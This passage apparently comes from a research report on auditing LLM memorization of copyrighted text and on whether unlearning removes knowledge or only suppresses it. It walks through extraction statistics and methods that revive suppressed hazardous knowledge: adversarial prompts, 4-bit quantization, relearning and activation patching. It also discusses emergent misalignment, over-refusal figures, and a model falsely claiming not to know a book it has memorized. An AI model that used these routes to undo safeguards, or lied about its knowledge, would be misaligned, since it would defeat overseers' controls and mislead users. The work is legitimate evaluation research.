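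The number of copies found also depends on how a copy is defined. In November 2025, OpenAI (2025) told the court the publishers had conceded that only 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the 20 million conversations might support their claim of verbatim copying. That is 200 to 1,200 conversations, many times more than 24, but "might support" is a much looser test than a confirmed copy.

OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 in a brief on October 23, according to PayAuthors. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that the publishers argued, in a brief filed the same day, that OpenAI copied whole articles to deliver news, which is also the publishers' purpose.

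The logs are weak evidence of what is in the model's weights, even if the sample is perfect. A low rate of reproduced text can mean that the model has memorized little, that safeguards blocked the output, or that few users asked for it. OpenAI describes several safeguards, including refusal training and a Bloom filter containing the passages that were easiest to reproduce in its own tests. The 88 million logs from before that filter, which Bloomberg Law reported on, should be better evidence about the model itself, but they still depend on what users typed.

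Deliberate tests of the same company's models gave very different results. OpenAI reports that its expert also used adversarial prompts on 19 randomly chosen articles, one from each news outlet, and recovered an average of 2.3 percent of their content. The publishers' experts sent more than 250 million prompts, some of them to models that OpenAI doesn't offer to the public. They recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works they tested, and those parts made up less than 4.4 percent of each work on average. In the authors' lawsuit, an expert used 5.3 million prompts and obtained a continuous passage of 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI emphasizes that this is only 0.62 percent of the book. The passage is also about 50 times as long as a researcher would need to establish that the model had memorized it.

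A small rate can still add up to many copies. The publishers' motion refers to tens of billions of stored ChatGPT conversations. At 1.2 per million, every 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 verbatim copies of text from the publishers' articles. Most would be a sentence or two long and would hardly replace a newspaper subscription, but a developer can't claim there are none.

### What a clean test proves

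In another study, OpenAI's expert prompted the models about 710 randomly chosen articles and collected more than 68,000 outputs, none of which copied an article. This result puts an upper limit on the true rate of copying but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

If a model copies text in a fraction p of its outputs, the chance of seeing no copies in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually accept a 5 percent risk of being wrong, so they look for the largest p that would still produce a clean result 5 percent of the time:

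(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A hundred outputs with no protected text show only that the model's rate of producing such text is probably below 3 percent, and a thousand show that it is probably below 0.3 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is 3 divided by the number of outputs. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, rounded up.

For 68,000 outputs, the limit is about 44 copies per million, which is 37 times the rate of 1.2 per million that the same expert found in the conversation logs. At the rate in the logs, a test of this size would find no copies more than nine times in ten. He would have needed about 2.5 million outputs with no copies to show that the rate was no higher than in the logs.

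The outputs weren't independent either, because each article had nearly 100. If the model has memorized only a few articles, testing the others more often won't find them. If we count articles instead of outputs, zero failures among 710 means that fewer than about 0.42 percent of articles would fail the same test. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, so as many as 45,000 could still fail.

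The same calculation applies to the novels. Suppose the developer draws 3,000 passages at random from the 1.36 million, tries each one once, and the model reproduces none. The developer can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in a thousand passages, or fewer than about 1,360 in all, would appear on a single try. The model could have memorized more than that, because a passage with a probability of 0.9 per token would fail to appear in 99.5 percent of single tries. The sample would need to contain hundreds of passages memorized that well before the test was likely to reveal even one. To rule out such passages, the developer would have to try each passage about 580 times, or use the weights to calculate the probabilities directly.

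## Testing whether forgotten knowledge comes back

Suppose the developer makes its model unlearn the 500 novels, and the model then passes every extraction test. The unlearning may have removed the novels or only suppressed them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference with a thought experiment. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, a model that learned this would have slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the date only if the weights afterwards would be the same in both cases, apart from random variation:

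I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning method, and I is mutual information, which measures how much the weights reveal about the answer.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so testers try to bring the knowledge back. The table lists their tests roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a pass shows | What may still be hidden |
|---|---|---|
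| Direct questions | Users who ask in the expected way don't get the material | Anything that a different wording would bring out |
| Rephrasing, translation and adversarial prompts | The block doesn't depend on one wording | Answers to prompts that nobody tried |
| Repeated sampling | The material is rare in the model's output | Text that the model almost never produces |
| Compression of the weights | The forgetting survives a routine step in deployment | Material behind a larger change to the weights |
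| Reading internal activations | The layers examined hold no trace that the tool can read | Traces in other layers or in another form |
| Relearning | A little further training doesn't revive the material | Material hidden in a way that this training didn't undo |

The ranking of these tests by strength isn't strict. Deeb and Roger note that activation probes do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, which scrambles internal activity, even though adversarial prompts can still draw out the knowledge. An auditor therefore can't rely on the strongest test alone.

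### Three benchmarks and what they miss

Researchers usually compare unlearning methods on TOFU, MUSE or WMDP. In TOFU, a model has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors. The main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one retrained without those authors, so a value near 1 means only that the test found no difference. The two-author version has only 40 questions, so the test can easily miss a difference.

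MUSE tests whether models can forget real text. In one part, a model has to forget BBC news articles. In the other, it has to forget the Harry Potter novels but keep the contents of a fan encyclopedia about them. MUSE measures whether the model still continues passages from the forgotten text word for word, whether it can answer questions about that text, whether an outsider can tell that it was trained on the text, and how much it retains of the material it was supposed to keep.

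WMDP, the multiple-choice proxy for weapons knowledge, doesn't come with a retrained model for comparison. Testers look for a score near the 25 percent expected from guessing, and use MMLU, a broad academic test, to check for damage to the model's other knowledge. Few MMLU questions are close to the hazardous subjects, so a method can remove knowledge of ordinary microbiology with little effect on the MMLU score.

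*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) added adversarial prompts to WMDP, along with 100 harmless expert questions on neighboring topics in each field. The table shows the percentage of biology questions that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights answered correctly.

| Method | Hazardous questions, asked directly | Hazardous questions, most effective adversarial prompts | MMLU | Harmless neighboring questions |
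|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 69 | – | 60 | 100 |
| RMU | 25 | 28 | 40 | 26 |
| ELM | 33 | 49 | 54 | 48 |
| NPO | 29 | 54 | 49 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26 | 60 | 37 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27 | 62 | 54 | 38 |

On direct questions, RMU and SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, look equally successful. Under adversarial prompts, the SimNPO model has 80 percent of the original model's lead over guessing, and the RMU model has 7 percent. But the RMU model also does no better than chance on the harmless questions, so it may resist extraction because it can no longer answer any biology questions. In a second model, Zephyr, RMU barely changed the MMLU score but cut correct answers to the harmless questions from 98 to 47 percent.

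A retrained model would probably lose some of this knowledge too, but the study did not include one for comparison. GPT-5.2 wrote the harmless questions, and a human expert checked only the ones on cybersecurity.

### Rephrasing, translating and repeating

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) applied four unlearning methods to TOFU and then tried eight kinds of adversarial prompt on the 40-question version. The model unlearned with SimNPO had a forget quality of 0.999, yet 74.7 percent of its responses leaked at least part of the answer. Leak rates for the four methods ranged from 72.8 to 84.3 percent, compared with 87.5 percent before unlearning.

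These rates probably exaggerate how much knowledge survived. They are measured against the original model rather than one that never saw the authors, and a model can guess some of the answers. In the paper's main example, the model correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which it could have guessed from the name. An automatic judge also counted a response as a leak if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person who checked ten responses agreed with seven of its verdicts.

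When the researchers asked the same questions plainly in seven other languages, only 33 of 1,116 responses leaked, or about 3 percent. This low rate may not mean the knowledge was gone, because the model had learned about the authors in English and may never have been able to answer well in Hindi or Japanese. An auditor who translates questions about the novels should therefore ask the original model the same questions.

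The format of the answer can affect a test's result as much as the wording of the question. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested an unlearned model on WMDP biology questions with an adversarial prompt added. The model was right 53.9 percent of the time when it only had to pick a letter, but 26.3 percent of the time when it had to write out the answer. Either figure alone would mislead, so they recommend reporting results for every format. *BLUR* (2025) addresses another gap in testing by combining a question about forgotten material with one about retained material in a single prompt.

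Repeated sampling works for facts as well as passages, but facts need a control because a model can guess them. If a model has a 1 percent chance of giving the right year for an event, it has a 63 percent chance of giving it at least once in 100 tries. A model that picks years at random from the same century would do equally well. The tester therefore has to compare the model's probability with that of a model that was not trained on the fact. Fifty-token passages from the novels don't need this control because they are too long for a model to guess.

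### Compressing the weights

Developers often use quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, to run a model on cheaper hardware. It isn't meant to change what the model knows. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that it can undo unlearning. At full precision, models unlearned with methods that protect general abilities retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After quantization to 4 bits per weight, they retained an average of 83 percent.

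The table shows MUSE's score for word-for-word recall of the Harry Potter novels. A perfect recitation scores 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without them | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with a retain term | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

The cause is rounding. If the largest weight in a group is 200, 4-bit storage keeps only multiples of 25, and 8-bit storage keeps multiples of about 1.6. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33. In 4 bits, both values become 25 and the change disappears. In 8 bits, they become 29.7 and 32.8, so the change survives. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) similarly explains that the retain term keeps changes small to avoid damage, and rounding then erases them.

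This is unusually good evidence of suppression because compression can't teach the model anything about the novels, and the retrained model's score didn't rise. The test also takes little work, and the developer may compress the model anyway before deploying it.

Passing the test is weaker evidence of removal, because a method can pass just by changing the weights more. Gradient ascent without a retain term scored zero before and after compression, but it had destroyed the model's knowledge of the material it was supposed to keep. Some newer methods do better. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its forgetting lasted through both 8-bit and 4-bit compression, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), compression raised SimNPO's score on one MUSE measure from 0 to 71, while the paper's own method stayed just below 1. A model retrained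 without the text scored 14, so even the successful method didn't produce a model that behaved as if it had never seen the text.

### Reading internal activations

A tester with access to the weights can look for the forgotten material in a model's activations. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations before and after unlearning and found that they hardly changed in the first two-thirds of the layers but diverged sharply in the later ones. This would be expected if the model still encodes the material and unlearning only changes its answer.

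In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to directly restore what image classifiers had lost after unlearning one category, such as birds. They used a sparse autoencoder, the tool that splits activations into recognizable features, to find the features most specific to birds. They then pushed these features strongly back toward their values in the original model. If the classifier recognized birds again, they concluded that unlearning had only suppressed the category. Most of the 12 unlearning methods failed this test in at least one layer, and several classifiers went from 0 to 100 percent accuracy on the unlearned category.

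However, the classifier retrained without bird pictures also went from 0 to as much as 99.6 percent. Jang and colleagues attribute this to its starting point, a model that had already learned general visual features from a huge collection of images. The test may also contribute, because it copies bird features from a model that can recognize birds and amplifies them tenfold. The only method that stayed at zero throughout resets some of the layers, which may leave the classifier unable to use the features that the test puts back.

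Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, copy activations in the opposite direction. They take them from the unlearned language model and insert them into the original model, one layer at a time, while the original model predicts a forgotten answer. If the inserted activations still carry the knowledge, the original model predicts the answer as well as before. If they don't, its prediction gets worse. The researchers then repeat the procedure with activations from a model that never trained on the material, to see how much worse the prediction should get. For each layer,

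erased share = drop with the unlearned model / drop with the never-trained model

Suppose the never-trained model's activations at one layer lower the log-probability of the answer by 2.0, and the unlearned model's lower it by 0.5. Unlearning has then erased a quarter of the knowledge in that layer. The final score is a weighted average across layers, with more weight on layers where the never-trained model's activations cause a larger drop.

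To check the score, they applied it to models trained without 0, 10, 50 or 100 percent of the TOFU material to be forgotten. The smallest models scored 0.002, 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000, respectively. The score was the best at identifying which models had trained on the material, and the most reliable overall, in a comparison of 20 measures that included 150 unlearned models. However, the comparison used a model with 1 billion weights and material about invented authors. The method also requires a model trained without the material, which for the 500 novels is the expensive model the developer was trying to avoid training.

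*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by comparing a model's activations for a question that names a subject, such as Harry Potter, with those for the same question without the name. Across many questions, the differences point in similar directions if the model has learned about the subject and scatter if it hasn't. This measure distinguished Harry Potter from TOFU's invented authors in all ten models tested. After unlearning, greater scatter tended to go with less recovery of the knowledge when the researchers put examples in the prompt, but the correlation was moderate, at about −0.5, and for other kinds of attack it could be reversed. The measure may help an auditor decide where to look, but it isn't enough to certify that the knowledge is gone.

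One objection to all such tests is that they may find traces the model can't use. For example, a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read an answer from the activations, may pick up a faint signal that the model's later layers ignore. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) produced this situation in a very small network. A suppressed signal remained readable, and whether it could return to the output depended on which parts of the network the researchers allowed to change. The paper doesn't claim that large language models work the same way. Lee, Kim and Jo's method largely answers the objection, because a working language model has to use the activations to predict the answer, and the never-trained model shows how much it could predict without them.

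### Retraining on other facts

A relearning test trains the unlearned model a little further and measures how much of the forgotten material returns. Training on the forgotten material itself makes the result hard to interpret, since it would teach that material to any model. In 2024, Deeb and Roger addressed this by training on some of the forgotten facts and testing the model on others.

The researchers used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and four sets of questions: the years of twentieth-century events, academic subjects from MMLU, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and invented birthdays. They made the model unlearn all the facts in a set, then retrained it on four-fifths of them, or 628 questions, and tested it on the other 157. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so correct answers on the 157 had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

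For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the retrained model reached at least 88 percent of the original model's accuracy with every unlearning method tested. Even when the researchers applied RMU so heavily that the model could only guess at questions about facts it was supposed to retain, retraining brought back most of the forgotten years.

The result was different for the invented birthdays, which the model had learned in a short extra round of training. Two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35 percent, close to what guessing would produce. This supports the suspicion that TOFU, which also uses extra training to teach the model about its fictional authors, is an easier test of forgetting than real novels are.

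An example shows how to calculate recovery. On four-choice questions, a model scores 70 percent before unlearning, 30 percent after it, and 65 percent after brief training on unrelated facts. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the original model was 45 points above chance. Unlearning reduced this to 5 points, and the training raised it to 40:

recovery = (65 − 25) / (70 − 25) = 40 / 45 = 89 percent

Deeb and Roger divide the raw scores instead, which here gives 65/70, or 93 percent. Subtracting the guessing level first is better, because otherwise a model that had forgotten everything would still have a recovery rate of 25/70, or 36 percent. With 314 questions, the total in Deeb and Roger's two test runs, the score of 65 is uncertain by about 5 points in either direction, so the true recovery, with guessing subtracted, could be anywhere from about 77 to 100 percent.

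Very brief retraining can bring back forgotten knowledge. Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a Zephyr model that had unlearned hazardous biology with RMU. Training on five examples of material the model was supposed to retain raised its accuracy from 29.9 to 62.4 percent. The original model had scored 64.4 percent, so retraining restored 95 percent of its lead over guessing. In Diamant and colleagues' tests of RMU on Zephyr, the most effective adversarial prompts reached only 36 percent accuracy, so a developer that tested only with prompts would have missed most of the surviving knowledge.

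The choice of retraining text also affects how much forgotten knowledge comes back. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model forget the full names of some TOFU authors, then retrained it either on questions about the same authors' birthplaces, jobs and other details or on questions asking for other authors' full names. The name questions brought back far more of the forgotten names. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, meaningless Latin filler text restored about as much as descriptions of Harry Potter did. An earlier comparison had concluded that closely related text works best, but it had given that text more training steps, so Yoon and colleagues give every set the same number of steps and report the highest recovery at any point. They also found that unlearning holds up better if the developer first rewrites the forget set in varied sentence forms.

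### Whether relearning teaches or reveals

Feng and colleagues object that a relearning test may add knowledge to the model rather than uncover what it already contained. They took Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, and trained it on questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. The model then did better on multiple-choice questions about the other invented authors, though it had no earlier knowledge of them to recover. The right answers presumably share a pattern that the wrong ones lack. A tester who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model would wrongly conclude that it had retained the knowledge.

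Adversarial prompts can do this too. Feng and colleagues calculate that an optimized 100-token prompt can carry about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the correct answers that such a prompt had produced in an earlier study. One such prompt raised a model's score on hazardous biology from 39.9 to 53.8 percent, even though the model had not been made to unlearn anything.

The remedy is a negative control. The tester gives the same training to a model that never saw the material and uses its score in place of the guessing level:

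recovery = (relearned − control) / (original − control)

In the example above, if the control stays at 25 percent, recovery is still 89 percent. If the control rises to 45 percent, recovery falls to 20/25, or 80 percent. If it reaches 65 percent, the test provides no evidence that knowledge came back. The original model should also get the same training, in case its score changes. Deeb and Roger ran a control for their invented birthdays, and a model that had never been trained on them scored at most 31.2 percent. They had no such control for facts from pretraining, because every available model has been trained on text about the twentieth century.

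Teaching can't explain all of the results. Latin filler contains nothing about Harry Potter, and five examples can't teach the answers to more than a thousand biology questions. The examples might teach the model a trick, such as picking the longest answer, which scores 46 percent on those questions. Even with that score as the control, Łucki and colleagues' model recovered 89 percent.

The publisher can supply a control for the 500 novels without anyone retraining a large model. The developer trains the unlearned model on 400 of the novels, then tries to extract passages from the other 100 and from a few novels the publisher has never released. If the model reproduces passages from the 100 but not from the unreleased novels, it had retained the 100 despite the unlearning. Sequels and books that quote one another should go in the same group so that the training doesn't reveal the test passages.

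### Tests that every method fails

A second objection is that testers can always make a test strict enough for every method to fail. Jang and colleagues' classifier failed a test even though it had been retrained without the material, so that test can't distinguish suppression from removal. A test that allows unlimited relearning is also too strict, because any model will recite a novel after enough training on it.

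This is a good reason to discard tests that the control fails, but the other tests remain useful. Retrained models pass the compression test and score 1 on Lee, Kim and Jo's measure. Small models treated with the distillation and gradient-masking methods described earlier also resisted relearning about as well as retrained models did. The standard can therefore be met, but no method has yet done so with little compute in a large model that had already finished training.

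A method can also fail a strict test and still satisfy the demand. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may require only that information be hard enough to reach, although they think this is difficult to measure. A publisher that only wants a model to stop reciting its text has little reason to care what training on 628 examples would bring back, unless someone can run that training.

### What an auditor should ask for

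Shankar and colleagues classify attackers by their level of access, with prompting alone at one end and holding the weights at the other. An auditor can choose tests the same way, based on what the model's users can do to it.

If the weights are public, users can do everything in the table at the start of this section, so the auditor should ask for all six tests. For the novels, this includes calculating the probabilities of passages directly, repeating the calculation at 8 and 4 bits, and running the relearning test with 400 novels for training and 100 for testing. The auditor needs the original model for comparison, the unreleased novels as a control, and questions about similar books from other publishers to check for damage to the model's other knowledge. If a few hours of training brings the novels back, the developer shouldn't claim to have removed them, because anyone who downloads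 the model can do the same training.

If the developer keeps the weights private but sells fine-tuning, customers can retrain the model without seeing inside it. The auditor should ask for relearning tests run through that service, with its usual limits and filters on. Because sentence form matters so much, the training examples should include ordinary fiction in the style of the novels as well as text about them. The developer should run the same fine-tuning jobs on the original model, and report the amount of training and the highest recovery at any step. Customers can't read activations, so tests that do are relevant only if the demand concerns what the weights contain.

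If the developer offers only a chat product, an auditor can cover most of what users can do by asking direct, rephrased, translated and repeated questions. The auditor should test every version in service, including compressed ones, since a developer may test the full-precision model and then deploy a 4-bit copy. Material can also return from outside the weights, through a search index or the product's memory of past conversations. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which testers could still extract about a fifth of some planted strings after the original records had been deleted, because summaries of them remained. A court that treats the weights as a copy would want more than chat testing. Only the developer could run the compression, activation and relearning tests, so the auditor would have to supervise them or get access to the model.

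Xu and colleagues recommend that testers, whatever their access to the model, set the pass marks before testing, start each test from a fresh copy of the model, and treat the reference model the same way. The report should separate tests that the model failed from tests that nobody ran. The developer should also repeat the tests after each update, because ordinary further training can unintentionally bring the novels back.

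## What legal measures do for and against safety

If the developer passes the audit and its model no longer recites the 500 novels, the developer has probably built a text filter, written refusal examples and learned to test for memorized text. Safety researchers can use some of this work, but measures that protect an author's sentences do much less to stop people from getting a dangerous procedure from the model.

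### Wording, personal facts and abilities

Copyright protects how an author expresses something, but anyone may use the facts and methods. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that the American statute denies protection to any idea, procedure, process or method of operation, however the author describes it. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its brief in the newspapers' case, relies heavily on this rule. "Nobody owns facts," the company's lawyers write, so no newspaper can stop ChatGPT from telling people that the New York Philharmonic has a new music director.

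Suppose one of the 500 novels is a thriller in which a hotel cleaner warns a new colleague, "Never mix bleach with anything that has ammonia in it, because the gas can kill you." The developer's filter lists every run of ten words in that sentence, so the model can't recite it. When a user asks what happens if the two products meet, the model answers that they react to form poisonous chloramines. The filter allows this answer because it shares no two consecutive words with the warning, and the publisher has no grounds for complaint. This is a good result, because people are safer knowing what is on the label of a bleach bottle. But if a textbook contained instructions for a weapon, the filter would likewise block the textbook's sentences and allow the same procedure in the model's own words. Checking for shorter runs wouldn't help, because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

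Copyright also protects some works more strongly than others. Haviv and colleagues describe novels with well-developed characters as having thick protection, so even a thorough rewording may infringe. Works that mostly convey facts or serve a practical function have thin protection, which covers only literal or nearly literal copying. A laboratory manual would usually have thin protection. Copyright therefore places the fewest restrictions on the texts most likely to contain dangerous procedures.

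Privacy law protects facts about a person, so a statement that a particular woman has epilepsy is personal data in any wording or language. The developer can still search for her name, address or phone number and block answers that contain them. Safety depends on what someone could do with the model's help, and the developer can't search for an ability in the same way.

Shankar and colleagues rank the defenses that each kind of material needs. They say personal data needs more than suppression, because an attacker can use statistical tests to tell whether a record was in the training data, or recover the record with a little retraining.

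| | Copyright | Privacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must prevent | Copying of an author's expression | Exposure of facts about an identifiable person | Help with a dangerous task |
| Does rewording solve the problem? | Usually for factual texts, often not for novels | No | No |
| How the developer finds the material | By matching text | By searching for names and other identifiers | By judging the subject of each document |
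| Minimum defense, according to Shankar and colleagues | Suppression | Weakening the traces inside the model | Removal |

Suppression is enough for copyright only if the weights stay private and no court treats them as a copy.

### How many failures are tolerable

OpenAI's expert found 1.2 verbatim copies of news text per million ChatGPT conversations, and the company argues that such a low rate is legally trivial. It compares its case to Google Books, in which the plaintiffs' experts extracted about 16 percent of a book and Google still won. The court accepted that Google might cost authors some sales, but asked whether the effect on the market was "meaningful or significant." The judge in New York may not accept the comparison, but fair use can cover a system that occasionally reproduces protected text.

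The same rate for dangerous answers would reveal very little, because it combines two quantities:

failures per conversation = share of conversations that ask × share of requests that succeed

Suppose users ask for help with a weapon in one conversation in a million and the model always helps. The failure rate is one per million conversations, slightly lower than OpenAI's figure, although the safeguards stopped nobody. If users ask in one conversation in a thousand and the model helps with one request in a thousand, the rate is the same but the safeguards work well. A publisher worried about lost sales cares about the total number of copies, but safety evaluators mainly need the share of requests that succeed, which they can't calculate from ordinary conversation logs unless someone identifies the requests.

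A determined user can also keep trying. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 independent attempts, someone who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95 percent chance of getting past it. OpenAI's expert sent about 500 adversarial prompts for each news article he tested this way and recovered far more text than ordinary users get by accident.

The consequences of a single failure differ even more. A leaked passage of 40 words rarely replaces the sale of a book, and a court can award damages for the infringement. A person who obtains a working procedure for a weapon can share it, and no payment can undo an attack. However, most alarming answers lead to no harm, because the user would also need materials and skill, and could often find the same information elsewhere. Tolerating almost no failures makes sense for the few subjects where one failure could kill many people, but applying that standard to every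 question about chemicals or locks would make a model useless.

### How harmless facts combine

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed argument that unlearning suits legal demands better than safety. They consider privacy and legal compliance the most viable use of unlearning because the developer has to remove specific, identifiable records. Controlling what a model can do is harder because an ability may depend on many pieces of knowledge from different fields, none of them dangerous alone.

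For example, a model that has forgotten every omelet recipe could still work one out when asked for a quick egg dish, because it still has the information that eggs set when heated, butter prevents sticking, and people fold thin foods over fillings. Barez and colleagues expect the same with chemical synthesis and software attacks, which a model might reconstruct from general chemistry or basic programming. A developer could therefore review each document separately, find nothing dangerous, and still train a model that combines their information into something dangerous.

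Their other main argument is that defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A model that has unlearned how security flaws work may miss one in the code it writes. Diamant and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Besides their biology tests, they asked a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights hazardous questions about cybersecurity and harmless expert questions on neighboring topics. The table gives the percentage it answered correctly.

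| Method | Hazardous questions, asked directly | Hazardous questions, most effective adversarial prompts | Harmless neighboring questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 44 | – | 97 |
| RMU | 27 | 27 | 25 |
| ELM | 30 | 33 | 38 |
| SimNPO | 28 | 39 | 35 |
| OrthoGrad | 28 | 40 | 57 |
| NPO | 36 | 42 | 77 |

None of the five methods separated hazardous knowledge from harmless knowledge well. NPO preserved more harmless knowledge than the other four, but under adversarial prompts the model still had 86 percent of its original lead over random guessing on the hazardous questions. RMU left almost nothing for an attacker to recover, but it also removed almost everything a defender could use.

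Barez and colleagues suggest making access depend on context, so that a security professional could use knowledge that the model withholds from others. The removable modules described earlier are one way to do this. This is of little use to a publisher, which objects to a model reciting a chapter almost regardless of who is reading.

The paper is an argument and a survey, not an experiment, and some of its claims go beyond the evidence. For example, it cites no experiment for its suggestion that a model made to unlearn weapons chemistry may develop new routes that are harder to detect. The later *Deep Ignorance* experiments showed that filtering training data could keep small models at chance on a proxy test for dangerous biology, but those models were poor at reasoning by current standards. The argument about combining facts probably gets stronger as models improve, because a model that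 can derive a missing step doesn't need to have read it.

### Whether training on copyright changes other behavior

Training a model to refuse requests for novels might also affect how it responds to other requests. The main reason to suspect this is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in general. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the replies didn't mention. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions. When the requests said the insecure code was for a computer security class, the effect almost disappeared, so the motive implied by the examples seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

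Later work has partly explained the effect. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), a pruning study, attributes some of it to a small set of weights that different harmful subjects share. The researchers found such weights using one harmful subject, then disabled them before training the model on another. The model could still learn the narrow task, but its bad behavior spread less. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training damages answers to some questions more than others. The model's internal activity on a question before that training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) also looks to the original model for an explanation, and asks whether the spread should be called "emergent" at all.

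Other researchers doubt that the effect is as robust as it seemed. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), narrow training produced misalignment, but the result was very sensitive to minor properties of the data. Differences in reply length explained most of a misaligned model's seemingly almost immediate recovery after training on a few good examples. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of reporting a single misalignment rate. Two models with similar rates can behave badly in different ways, and a model that has merely lost some ability can look misaligned.

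The experiment closest to a compliance measure removed refusals instead of adding them. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter models to stop refusing requests in one area, either cybersecurity or general safety, then measured refusals in seven areas. Refusals also fell in untargeted areas, such as bias, and the effect spread further when the training targeted general safety. Adding a small amount of retain data (examples meant to preserve existing behavior) from the affected areas largely restored the lost refusals. A developer that relaxes its copyright refusals after winning a case or buying a license should therefore check that its model still refuses to help with weapons.

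Copyright training usually pushes models toward refusal, and its most likely side effect is too much caution. Models already refuse some harmless requests on copyright grounds. The insecure-code experiments give little reason to expect anything worse, because politely refusing to recite a novel doesn't imply a malicious motive.

No published study appears to have directly tested how copyright training affects a model's other behavior. In its brief in the authors' case, OpenAI (2026) cites internal evaluations and calls its copyright training "enormously successful" at teaching models to refuse copyright-related requests. Its account of that training gives no results for other kinds of request.

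A developer could run a simple test with two copies of a model, training one to refuse requests for protected text and the other on the same number of ordinary replies of the same length. The developer would then compare how often each copy helps with dangerous requests, refuses harmless ones, and makes false statements, and report each result separately. A general ability test would show whether one copy had simply become worse at everything. Repeating the experiment several times with differently worded training examples would guard against the sensitivity that *An Emergent Mirage* found.

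### What a refusing model can still do

Refusals also make a model's abilities harder to measure. Suppose a model could correctly answer 80 percent of a set of four-choice questions about hazardous biology, but refuses 60 percent of them, whether or not it could have answered correctly. An evaluator who counts refusals as wrong answers gets a score of 32 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. One who counts only the answered questions gets 80 percent. The lower score describes the product fairly well, but the higher one is closer to what someone could get from the weights after training away the refusals.

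*The Alignment Veto* (2025) documents a similar gap for cultural knowledge. It tested 26 models on questions about 16 countries. Chat-trained models refused 23.9 percent of sensitive questions and 12.4 percent of harmless ones. On some topics, a model refused to answer even though its internal probabilities matched the human comparison data. Model size did not predict the difference between a model's two refusal rates, but in two model families the difference grew with each stage of training after pretraining. These refusals therefore reflect how a developer trained its model more than what the model has learned.

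Copyright rules can distort safety tests that have nothing to do with copyright. Some models in *ConfidenceBench* cited copyright when asked only to pick one of four letters. An evaluator who asks a model to complete a passage from a biology textbook could get a copyright refusal and wrongly record that the model doesn't know the biology. This error can be large. The Llama model that seemed to have lost most of its books after chat training recited them again after fine-tuning.

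To measure ability, an evaluator needs a version of the model that follows instructions but has no refusal training, with the output filters turned off. Permission to fine-tune that version helps reveal abilities that a few prompts would miss, and access to token probabilities shows whether the model came close to giving a correct answer. The evaluator should then run the same questions on the finished product. In the example above, the two scores would be 80 and 32 percent, so 48 points of apparent safety depend on refusals that would disappear if someone stole the weights and retrained the model.

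Developers have good reasons to restrict access to models without safeguards, since attackers would want those versions. In the newspapers' case, the plaintiffs' experts were able to test models that OpenAI doesn't offer to the public. Safety evaluators usually have no lawsuit to support such a request, so they depend on the developer's agreement.

### Refusing and claiming not to know

When a user asks for chapter 3 of one of the novels, a model can answer that it won't reproduce copyrighted text, or that it doesn't know the book. If the model has memorized the chapter, the second answer is false. Both answers withhold the chapter, but the refusal gives an auditor a reason to look further, while the claim not to know the book suggests that there is nothing to find.

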